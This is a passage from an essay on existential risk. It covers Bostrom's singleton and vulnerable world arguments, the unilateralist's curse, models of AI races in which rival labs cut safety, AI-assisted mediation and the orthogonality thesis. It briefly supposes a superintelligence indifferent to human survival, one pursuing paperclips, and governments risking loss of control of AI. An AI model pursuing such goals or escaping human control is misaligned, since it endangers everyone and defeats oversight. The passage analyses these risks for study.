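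However, these figures are upper bounds, and the known hazards appear to be much smaller. Milan Ćirković's *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019) cites a traditional estimate of about 1 in 100 million a year for extinction by asteroid, and puts the rate of the largest supervolcanic eruptions at about twice that. Even if every such eruption wiped out humanity, the two hazards together would have only about a 0.03% chance of causing extinction within 10,000 years. A singleton could reduce this further with refuges, food stocks and asteroid monitoring. Unknown natural hazards could raise the total, but the record of human survival limits how large they can be.

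Our record of surviving natural hazards may mislead us, because nobody would be here to study it if our species had died out. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall conclude that this is unlikely to affect their bounds on extinction risk from those hazards. But they stress that the record offers no similar guarantee about dangers that did not exist for most of human history. The singleton's safety therefore depends mainly on whether it can avoid the dangers people create.

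The case for Stone Age humanity is weaker. At the same bounds on annual extinction risk, 1 in 14,000 and 1 in 87,000, Stone Age people would have had a 24% and 79% chance, respectively, of surviving the 20,000 years to the present. Their true chance may have been much higher, but they had no way to watch for asteroids and would have needed far longer than we would to reach the stars.

### Does "wise" assume the result?

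If "wise" meant "certain to avoid disaster", the claim that a wise singleton survives would be trivially true. Bostrom's wording leaves some room for this reading, because he counts only "well-directed" concern as wise, and concern that ended in extinction was arguably badly directed. Earlier in the book, he suggests thinking of wisdom as the ability to get the important things approximately right (p. 55), and a singleton that always did this would survive almost by definition.

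A stricter definition would describe how the singleton behaves, without mentioning whether it succeeds. Suppose a wise singleton is one that cares about people 10,000 years from now as much as people today, and studies the known risks before every step. It could still make a fatal mistake. Around 1930, chemists introduced CFCs as a safer replacement for poisonous and flammable refrigerants. Nobody realised until the 1970s that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. A careful singleton might approve something that looks just as safe but has much worse effects. On this definition, Bostrom's claim is more interesting, but "almost certainly" seems too strong.

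Even on the generous reading, the claim has content, because some groups lack the necessary capability however wise they are. A dozen castaways on a small island would probably die out eventually, and wise dolphins would have great trouble smelting metal.

The Stone Age example is harder to defend, because it doesn't clearly separate wisdom from capability. To be alert to existential risks, people 20,000 years ago would have had to know that a whole species can die out and what might cause it. Either that knowledge counts as part of their wisdom, in which case the example gives them abilities they didn't have, or it doesn't, and they could hardly have been wise in Bostrom's sense. Most of this difficulty disappears for present-day humanity, because people already know about many of the main risks, even if they don't act accordingly.

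### Would a singleton last, and would it keep going?

A singleton has no external opponents, but one made of people could break up from within. Bostrom describes how power might unravel in a group of a hundred people (p. 89). Sixty of them seize control from the rest. Thirty-five of the sixty then shut out the other twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five shut out the other fifteen. Members who foresee this have a good reason to defend the original rules, which may stop the process from starting. A single unified AI would not have this problem.

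Even a small risk of collapse builds up over time. If a singleton had a 1% chance per century of breaking up or abandoning its caution, it would have a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years but only a 37% chance of lasting 10,000, which is lower than the survival rate at the highest natural risk in the table. No government has lasted near 10,000 years, so 1% per century may be optimistic. People might form another singleton after a collapse, but in the meantime rivals could race to build whatever the old one had postponed.

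A singleton could also last indefinitely without settling much of the universe. A wise singleton above the threshold is by definition *able* to do so, but it might decide not to. Bostrom lists several reasons why a singleton might leave a technology undeveloped (p. 281). It may have no use for the technology, find it too expensive, object to it on principle or have promised not to build it. It may also fear for its own stability, as a world government might if a technology would help rebels. And no arms race would push it to develop the technology. If it kept finding good reasons to wait, it could stagnate permanently, which Bostrom elsewhere counts as a kind of existential catastrophe.

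The danger depends on the kind of singleton. It could be a tyranny, but Bostrom points out that it could also be "rambunctiously diverse", or limit itself to enforcing a few rules set by treaty (pp. 275–276). A singleton that only banned the most dangerous technologies would leave people free to invent everything else, but it might not notice a secret laboratory. Watching everybody closely enough to find the laboratory would reduce the risk of an accident there, but would also make it easier for the singleton to suppress useful change.

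### Would settling space lead to war?

The top of Bostrom's diagram may not be a good place to end up. In a 2018 article, the philosopher Émile Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, argued that people who spread through space would evolve into many species with their own political and religious traditions. These species would fight or live in constant fear of one another, as Thomas Hobbes expected people to do without a government. Torres thought this would probably cause enormous suffering.

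Ćirković replies that natural selection produced aggression, and that beings who had moved beyond biology would no longer be aggressive. Minds that lived as software and could copy themselves easily would have no genes to pass on and little reason to fight over territory.

This reply is not very convincing, because two groups with no inherited aggression could still want the same star. Ćirković accepts that different goals and ideologies can cause conflict, but argues that conflict need not become violent. Later in the paper, he expects a being devoted to making spaceships to make "short work" of one devoted to making paperclips, and to fill the universe with its own values. If values spread by winning such contests, something much like natural selection is still going on.

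Ćirković is more persuasive about the weapons Torres mentioned, which could destroy entire galaxies. He calculates that scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take at least 6×10⁵⁰ joules, the energy released by completely converting the mass of more than 3,000 Suns. It would also take tens of millions of years, giving the enemy plenty of time to prepare. But an attacker would not need to scatter the stars if it could kill everyone who lived near them.

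Ćirković's best point is that settlements differ greatly in how far apart they are. Messages take minutes or hours to cross the solar system and years or decades to reach nearby stars, which he compares to the delays ancient empires faced. Torres's worries become plausible only across the galaxy or between galaxies, where delays reach thousands or millions of years. His argument is therefore a poor reason to oppose a colony on Mars, but it remains a serious objection to settling a large part of the accessible universe, the outcome that defines Bostrom's threshold.

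Staying on Earth has risks too. Ćirković argues that without space technology, natural disasters would end humanity within a "minuscule fraction" of the time the Earth remains habitable. This seems exaggerated, at least for asteroids. If the chance of a fatal impact is 1 in 100 million a year, the average wait for one is 100 million years, about a tenth of the billion years or so that the Earth probably has left. That would be plenty of time to work out how distant settlements could live in peace.

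Bostrom suggests one way to keep them from diverging (p. 100). Before launching any probes, the singleton could build its values into their software and protect them with encryption and error-correcting codes, so that the probes would almost never pass on random mutations. Settlements too far apart to communicate would still have the same aims. This might work for machines with a fixed goal. But people, and machines that keep learning, can start from identical principles and reach different conclusions, as followers of the same scripture often do. The singleton could prevent this only by making settlers unable to change their minds, and then any mistake in its original values would spread to every star they reached.

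## Why might coordination and wisdom matter more than capability?

According to Bostrom, humanity "merely" lacks unity and wisdom. He puts "merely" in quotation marks (p. 103), presumably because nobody has come close to removing either obstacle.

Removing one of these obstacles would not remove the other. Wise governments might all see a danger but not trust one another enough to avoid it. A united world might agree on a decision that turns out to be fatal.

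### Two ways to ignite the atmosphere

In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller, who was working on the American atomic bomb, realised that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 proved them right. A later calculation was wrong because scientists assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in a hydrogen bomb would contribute nothing to the explosion. They expected the bomb's 1954 test, called Castle Bravo, to yield about 6 megatons, and 8 at most, but it yielded 15.

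*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) imagines that the first nuclear test really could have set the atmosphere on fire. If the scientists had found a 1% chance of this and needed ten more years to be certain, they would presumably have wanted everyone to wait. But they would also have feared that Hitler would not, and might have gone ahead with the test. They would then have taken a risk they understood because they could not coordinate with their enemy.

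Now suppose the danger had been as easy to overlook as the extra lithium. Even a united world would have gone ahead, believing the benefits outweighed the risks, and everyone would have died. A treaty with Germany could have prevented the disaster in the first version but not in this one, where people would have needed a better understanding of the physics.

Uniting the world would not automatically make it wise, either. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom points out that a country that reduces existential risk receives only a small part of the benefit, because most of it goes to other countries and to future generations. A world state would include every country, but its citizens would still receive only a small fraction, with the rest going to future generations. If they cared only about themselves, they would spend too little on safety, however well they cooperated.

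### Technology, insight and coordination

The same paper describes humanity's position in terms of technology, global coordination, and insight into how to use our capabilities. Bostrom thinks we ultimately need a great deal of all three, but that the shortest path there may not be the safest, because gaining certain technologies before having enough insight and coordination might invariably doom a civilisation.

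More coordination at the wrong level can also do harm. As Bostrom notes, the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda. People had learned to coordinate within countries much better than between them.

Even insight can be dangerous. In the 1930s, the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues not to publish research on nuclear chain reactions. Someone in his position has to explain the danger to be convincing, but every explanation spreads the idea a little further.

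Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. A rocket can stand on the launch pad for years, or drift through space for far longer, but in between it soon runs out of fuel. Throttling back to a hover would only delay the crash. It does better to burn fuel faster for a while and escape the Earth's gravity. Bostrom concludes that we should look for a sustainable trajectory instead of trying to make our present state last as long as possible.

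This is consistent with his view that a wise singleton could safely go slowly, though the two seem to conflict. A singleton could hold back a dangerous technology for as long as it liked, whereas in a divided world somebody may develop it while everyone else waits. The thrust that humanity needs may be mostly insight and coordination, so the analogy isn't a reason to speed up technology. Bostrom also stresses that, unlike the rocket's problem, ours has no known solution.

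### The urn of inventions

Bostrom also compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed blessings or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We have not drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than care. He writes that "we can invent but we cannot un-invent", so nobody could put a black ball back.

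His main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. If one person in a million would use such a bomb to destroy a city, about 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion would do so. A nuclear bomb actually needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but nobody knew this in advance.

According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from committing a terrible crime, and the world has no reliable way to solve its most serious coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even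 if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

He describes four kinds of vulnerability.

| Bostrom's example | Who causes the disaster | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | A few people who want destruction | Extremely effective policing |
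| A safe nuclear first strike | Powerful states that fear one another | Strong global governance |
| Much worse global warming | Billions of people, each doing slight harm | Global governance, so that every state regulates |
| A physics experiment that destroys the Earth | People who would go ahead even if they were well coordinated | More care and better understanding |

The physics experiment is mainly a failure of wisdom, while better coordination could prevent the other three disasters. Those three also show why coordination may matter more as technology improves, because an invention that increases what humanity can do may also increase what a small group can do to everyone else.

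Improving people's characters would not help much with "easy nukes", weapons of mass destruction that individuals could easily make. Bostrom guesses that halving the number of people who want mass destruction would reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. A new weapon might let one person kill a million people, or everybody alive. If a single user could kill everybody, it hardly matters whether there are 8,000 potential users or 4,000.

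People could also try to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones, such as better monitoring of disease outbreaks before machines that let anyone print DNA. This may delay the danger, but it fails if destruction is always easier than defence. For general protection, Bostrom thinks we would need both very strong global governance and policing that could stop almost any individual. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, which AI would monitor. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

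The essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* rejects worldwide state surveillance as a remedy even if the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. Bostrom does not claim to know that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

To show how a civilisation could miss the danger, Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) describes an imaginary planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and deserts of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But burning magnesium is hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so they would be safe only until one of them learned enough chemistry to set the deserts alight with a little oxygen and a strong spark.

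Nielsen contrasts this with a friendly world, in which civilisation is extremely unlikely to discover anything so destructive, even without new controls. He doesn't know which world we live in. He hopes to keep most of the benefits of liberal institutions and open science while making safety more profitable, perhaps by taxing dangerous AI as some countries tax carbon.

### One optimist is enough

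Suppose ten laboratories could each release a technology that would do more harm than good. All ten want what is best for the world, but each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to release it. If they judge independently, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance that at least one releases it. With N laboratories that each have a chance p of making the mistake, the chance of a release is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For a hundred laboratories with the same 5% chance of error, that is over 99%.

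Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It can arise even when nobody is selfish or biased. In their model, each person estimates the value of an action with a random error that is as likely to be too high as too low. Anyone can act alone, so the most optimistic person decides for the whole group, however cautious the others are. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, each person has a 16% chance of thinking the action worthwhile. With five people, the chance that at least one of them thinks so is 58%.

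Many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have introduced wild rabbits. In 1859, a landowner called Thomas Austin imported some to hunt, thinking a few would do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The 40% figure depends on the laboratories making mistakes independently. If all ten relied on the same report, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the risk would fall back to 5%. Real AI companies are probably somewhere in between, since they read much of the same research and hire one another's staff.

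One remedy is for each actor to demand stronger evidence when others could also act. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, good and bad initiatives are equally common and estimates of their value are very noisy. A single actor should go ahead if its estimate is above zero. If there are four actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate is at least 1, though only about one initiative in six is really that valuable.

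Another remedy is to decide together. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms. They resumed it after scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in 1975. Even letting the tallest person decide would work well in the model, because the tallest person is no more likely than anyone else to be too optimistic.

A rule that requires everyone's consent has the opposite fault. If a good treaty needs ten signatures and each country has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, the treaty has a 40% chance of failing.

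History also offers a strong objection to deferring to the group. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, though most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act alone. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember their successes better than their failures. They also suggest that, if people used to defer too much to authority, the curse may have usefully counteracted that. Either way, the case for acting alone is weakest when a mistake would be irreversible and would affect everyone.

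### Why rivals take fewer precautions

The laboratories in that example all wanted the same thing, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

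Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that μ is 2, e is 1, and nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that reduces its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by half a point. If there are two teams, each would otherwise win half the time, so the reduction also adds half a point to the team's risk of causing a disaster. The gain and the loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to go below full safety.

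With five teams, each would have won only a fifth of the time, so a team that makes the same reduction loses a fifth of a point and still gains half a point. All five keep reducing their safety until it reaches 40%, which raises the chance of disaster to 60%. At that level, a win is so likely to end in disaster that no team gains by reducing safety further.

The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 2, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

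| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = ½ | Five teams, e = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Halving the enmity reduces the risk in every case where there is any. More surprisingly, knowing rivals' capabilities increases the risk here. When everyone's capability is public and e is 1, a leader that is only 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of just 30%, because at any higher level the runner-up could overtake it by taking more risk. A leader that did not know its rival was so close would not have this reason to reduce safety.

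However, adding teams sometimes lowers the chance of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take the most risk, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With μ at 4 and e at ½, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

The model assumes that making AI safer always slows development. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that competition doesn't always make development less safe, since liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. For example, if customers refuse to buy an AI system that deletes their files, the company that prevents such deletions may also win the race.

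Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how people behave in a simple race. In each round, two players chose between safe development, which took them one step forward, and unsafe development, which took them one and a half. The unsafe choice also paid more right away, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

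The researchers expected players to be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and expected attitudes to risk to predict people's choices, but the data supported neither prediction. In a further analysis of 338 players, people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so, and when they were falling behind. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed. They recommend reducing competitive pressure, but all the pairs competed under the same rules, so the experiment can't show what less pressure would do.

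Whether countries are bound to race depends largely on how much they mind coming second. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side cares about its capability relative to its rival's. A side that pauses alone falls behind, so both race, even though both would be safer if neither did.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) considers how self-interest could favour a moratorium instead. In its two-country model, winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A country that races has a safety level of 0.85. If W is 0.1 and a disaster is worth 0, the loser of a safe contest gets 0.9, while a country sure to win an unsafe race can expect only 0.85. Each country would then rather pause, provided the other pauses too. If W is 0.5, the loser of a safe contest gets only 0.5, and a country that expects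 to lose may be tempted to race. Diplomats could therefore make a pause more likely by agreeing in advance to share the benefits, which would reduce W.

### What governments are trying in 2026

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have started to talk about AI. In September they announced regular talks and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, as Catherine Thorbecke describes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary said the two leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. But no written statement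 from the talks contains that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026).

Talks like these could reduce enmity, which helps in every version of the race model. But a vague agreement gives neither side much reason to believe the other will slow down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing would make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety research. It also suggests that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

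Openness is a difficult problem for the negotiators. The same work predicts that a race would promote secrecy, making it harder for the public to debate the risks, but in the race model, knowing a rival's capability often makes disaster more likely. These points are compatible because they concern different information. A channel for reporting incidents can warn a rival about a dangerous kind of failure without revealing who is ahead. A treaty that limited capability would make it harder to share information about risks without revealing capability, because inspectors would have to find out how capable each side's systems were.

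*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the publication Transformer, compares three major proposals by members of the US Congress to regulate the most advanced AI. None was law as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so the most optimistic company could no longer decide for everyone. Another proposal, the draft SAFE AI Act, would hold developers liable for harm that their models unintentionally caused to third parties, which would make cutting corners less profitable.

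National laws can only partly solve the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if everyone defers to their own country's law, the problem reappears between countries, and the government with the most favourable view of a technology is the most likely to allow it.

In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. If all 21 G20 members had to sign, and each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly refusing, the compact would fail about two-thirds of the time. A smaller agreement might be enough at first, since American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models.

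### The case against a singleton

These arguments seem to favour having fewer independent decision-makers, and a singleton would have only one. But a singleton could make a mistake permanent. Bostrom warns that a world government would be a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology or a special interest group captured it, it might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way to live. Surveillance could also help despots prevent rebellion, and people who were always on camera might stop expressing unpopular opinions. Bostrom says he is not giving an overall verdict on such a government.

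Competing societies may be better than a single world government at finding and correcting mistakes. If ten countries each have an independent 5% chance of discovering a much better form of government, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them finds it, and then the others can copy it. A world government that made only one attempt would have a 5% chance. The calculation is the same as for the ten laboratories, but here the extra attempts are good. Independence helps when successes spread and failures stay local, as with a foolish tax reform that damages one country, but it does harm when a single failure can reach everyone, as with an engineered virus.

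The natural compromise is to decide together only about the few things that could destroy everyone. Bostrom says his argument supports no more than this. A government would only have to suppress activities that nearly everyone strongly opposes, and an international body would only have to settle disputes that would be devastating if left unresolved.

However, his argument does not require the international body to be legitimate. He notes that, as far as the vulnerable world hypothesis is concerned, one superpower dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency would suffice. People who fear tyranny could accept his reasoning about the urn and still reject a dominant superpower as the answer.

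Rejecting a singleton does not guarantee that people will be free to choose their future, because competition might determine it instead. Suppose one society grows by 2% a year by putting all its spare resources into growth, while another grows by 1% because it also spends on art, leisure and the care of the old. If both could keep this up for 1,000 years, the ratio of the first society's size to the second's would increase about 19,000-fold. Nearly everyone would then live in a society without art or leisure, even if nobody had wanted that and the two societies had never fought.

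Bostrom lists several processes of this kind that could waste humanity's potential, including economic competition among machine intelligences and a race to settle space that burns up resources just to get there first. He adds that reaching technological maturity might be the last and best chance to form a singleton. If humanity split into competing factions at that point, it might never reunite.

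### Is avoiding catastrophe nearly all that matters?

Bostrom recommends that people who want to do the most good for humanity as a whole maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He calls this rule of thumb maxipok. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that the rule can favour the wrong kind of world government.

In its main example, small terrorist groups have biological weapons that could kill everyone, and there is a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would eliminate that risk, but it would also permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable. If a future in which humanity survives without the government is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. Under Maxipok, the government is still the better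 choice, because a 5% loss is not drastic enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

Maxipok would be a good guide if nearly all possible futures were either excellent or almost worthless, since only the chance of avoiding the worthless ones would then matter much. *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes Bostrom's suggestion that many sufficiently good civilisations would eventually move towards the best possible path. Its counterexample is an immortal dictator of the world who might never discover what is valuable, might discover it and not care, or might deliberately avoid finding out. The resulting society could be anywhere between terrible and excellent, and it could stay that way.

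The dictator example shows that a civilisation can survive without improving, but it doesn't show how likely a permanent loss is. The numbers in the world government example are invented. If the risk of extinction were 10% instead of 1%, the future without the government would be worth only 90, and the government would be the better choice.

The design of the government matters too. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that major international treaties should need explicit renewal, so that later generations can reconsider them. If a renewal clause reduced the permanent loss from 5% to 0.5%, the future with the government would be worth 99.5, and avoiding even a 1% risk of extinction would justify the government.

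## Could superintelligence supply the missing coordination and wisdom?

Drafting a treaty, spotting a danger in time and weighing the interests of future generations are largely intellectual tasks. A system that was far better than people at nearly every kind of thinking should be good at these too. If so, humanity's indirect reach includes better institutions and judgement, which people could get, like a new drug, by building a machine that produces them.

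Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects that an aligned superintelligence, meaning one that does what people intend, could advise on the likely consequences of "world-scale decisions", help countries avoid war and counter new biological weapons. But people may need some coordination and wisdom to build such a system safely, before it can help them, and more to use it well.

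### Better inspectors and better estimates

Many agreements fail because neither side can tell whether the other is complying. Suppose two countries promise to limit their AI systems. A country that cheats gains 10 if nobody notices and loses 50 if inspectors catch it. If inspectors catch one cheat in ten, the average gain from cheating is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. If AI helped them catch three in ten, perhaps by comparing satellite images with electricity use, the average would be 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8. Both countries would then do better to comply, even if they trusted each other no more than before.

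AI might also make inspections less intrusive. A country may refuse to admit foreign inspectors because they would learn its military secrets. An AI inspector could search the country's records and report only whether it had kept the agreement, and the country could then delete the AI. But both sides would have to be confident that nobody had tampered with the inspector. Cheats could also use AI to hide violations, so more capable AI would help here only if it helped inspectors more than cheats.

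If people could judge the effects of their actions more accurately, they would have less need to agree before acting. In the five-person example of the unilateralist's curse, there was a 58% chance that at least one person would misjudge a harmful action and go ahead. If AI advice halved the size of their errors, the chance would fall to 11% without any agreement among them. No such adviser exists yet for most questions, since the best AI forecasters are only about as accurate as professionals. And if all five relied on the same adviser, one flaw in it could mislead them all.

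### Can AI help people agree?

The best-known experiment on AI mediation tested the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whose theory of democracy centres on open discussion. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) had small groups of people write their opinions on a social or political question. One language model drafted statements that the group might accept, and a second predicted how strongly the members would endorse each draft. The members then criticised a statement, and the system revised it.

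The study involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that participants rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased than those of human mediators, and that about 56% preferred them. Groups were also less divided after the process, but not when people only read one another's opinions.

A 56% preference is a modest lead, since 50% would be a tie. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) quotes Tessler and colleagues' view that the main promise lies in saving time, treating people fairly and working at scale, more than in any "superhuman" skill. It also reports that the first drafts weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers. After the round of criticism, the statements tended to give minorities more than their proportional share, which may or may not be a flaw,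 depending on what one thinks a compromise should do.

Later work has found obstacles in people's attitudes to AI. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study in which people were less willing to join a discussion if AI would run it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. Participants saw no AI output, so experience might change their minds. If it doesn't, AI mediators could produce agreement mainly among people who already like AI.

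Time is another obstacle. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but each participant still has to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This would save time, but it might lose one of the benefits that Tessler and colleagues found, because people who don't take part in a discussion have less reason to change their views.

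Some critics doubt that agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation in Habermas's sense, in which people reason freely and need not agree. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, similarly argues that AI should support the human relationships involved in democratic participation.

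A bigger limitation for Bostrom's purposes is that people in these groups could endorse a statement without giving up territory, money or a lead in technology. Two governments might both admire an AI's summary of their common ground and still refuse to act on it.

### Who recognises good advice?

People can often recognise good work that they could not do themselves. Someone who can't cook can still tell a good meal from a bad one by eating it. Advice about what to value can't be tested this way, so people tend to judge it by the values they already have. A government that thinks only about the next election will find an adviser's long-term recommendations too expensive, and a cult leader will prefer an adviser who confirms the cult's beliefs.

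Nielsen (2024) argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that a perfectly obedient superintelligence could do great damage if it took orders from a group like Aum Shinrikyo, a doomsday cult that sought weapons to kill nearly all humans. He thinks how much power a system confers matters more than whether someone controls it.

People may not have to recognise the wisest adviser straight away. A slightly better adviser could teach them to recognise a better one, as good teachers do, and they could repeat the process. This applies the idea of a chain of creation to judgement. But a persuasive adviser could also lead people somewhere worse through small steps that each seem to them like progress.

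### Automating philosophy

In 2024, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt and the research group AI Impacts announced an essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy. They argued that advanced AI will confront people with many unfamiliar, very high-stakes decisions, and that how well people choose will probably come to depend on the quality, reliability and spread of automated thinking about new situations. They suggested that this kind of AI might be worth developing ahead of other kinds, and that hardly anyone was working on it.

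Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, explains why it could be hard. *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019) starts from the claim that a good long-term future requires right answers to many philosophical questions that people find very difficult. Dai lists several ways this might still go well:

- People solve the important problems first and build the answers into AI.
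- They come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and build that in instead.
- AI learns to do philosophy from people.
- Humanity agrees to halt technological progress before settling space, and spends thousands or millions of years reflecting.
- AI protects those users who care about philosophy until they find the answers.

Dai thinks competition, poor coordination and human weaknesses make it hard to complete any of these without something going wrong. The fourth needs the kind of global agreement that people hoped AI would supply.

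The second shows most clearly that we lack a reliable way to check answers. An AI can practise mathematics by itself because a computer can check its proofs, but nobody has a program that checks philosophical arguments. If people rate the arguments instead, training rewards whatever they find convincing. For example, philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether it is good to create extra happy people. Each answer has implications that many of them consider absurd, yet a superintelligence could probably write a brilliant case for either one.

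One partial test would be to train an AI only on texts written before 1700 and see whether it concludes that slavery is wrong. If it did, that would suggest it could improve on the opinions it had learned from. But the test takes present-day opinion as the correct answer, so it could not show whether an AI was right about a question that everyone today gets wrong.

### Would a superintelligence be wise anyway?

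According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, an agent with "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake (*Superintelligence*, p. 107). For example, a chess program searches for moves that lead to a win, but changing one minus sign would make it search just as skilfully for moves that lose. If the thesis is right, greater intelligence does not reliably bring good aims with it, so people would still need to recognise wisdom.

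The thesis concerns what is possible, so it doesn't imply that all combinations are equally likely. "More or less" also allows for exceptions, since a very simple mind could not represent a very complicated goal. But the thesis still matters a great deal for Bostrom's sense of "wise", because that includes substantial concern for the distant future. A superintelligence might understand every existential risk better than people do and not care whether any of them happened.

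Petersen argues that a superintelligence would have to learn any complicated goal, and he thinks this learning would probably make it ethical. He begins with a puzzle inspired by David Hume. To learn that one goal is better than another, an agent needs a standard. If the standard is a further goal, that was the agent's final goal all along. If there is no standard, the change is arbitrary and the agent has learned nothing.

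Yet people do seem to learn what they want. When Scrooge comes to value company over money, we think he has changed for the better. Petersen proposes judging such changes by coherence, or how well all of an agent's beliefs and aims fit together. Coherence is definite enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself.

Coherence has to extend over time, so a coherent agent needs its later selves to cooperate with it. Petersen borrows the example of Hortense, who never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on the anaesthetic, although she knows she will be horrified and cancel when the day comes. To carry out her plan, she would have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital.

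A program can be copied, split or merged, so the line between its later self and somebody else is blurred. Petersen therefore expects a superintelligence to see its successors as carrying on its own aims. By the same reasoning, he argues, it would see itself as carrying on its designers' aims. If they wanted paperclips, it would ask why. It would conclude that they wanted useful ones, which would give it a good reason not to turn people into paperclips. The designers' aims are bound up with other people's in the same way, so the machine would end up looking for aims that fit together across everyone. Petersen thinks this plausibly amounts to ethical reasoning.

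The backward step is the weak one. I may want my successors to share my aims because that helps me achieve them, but this gives me no reason to adopt the aims of whoever made me. Grown children often understand why their parents raised them to join the family business, and still become musicians. Two things can also differ without a sharp line between them, as noon differs from midnight even though nobody can name the second at which day becomes night.

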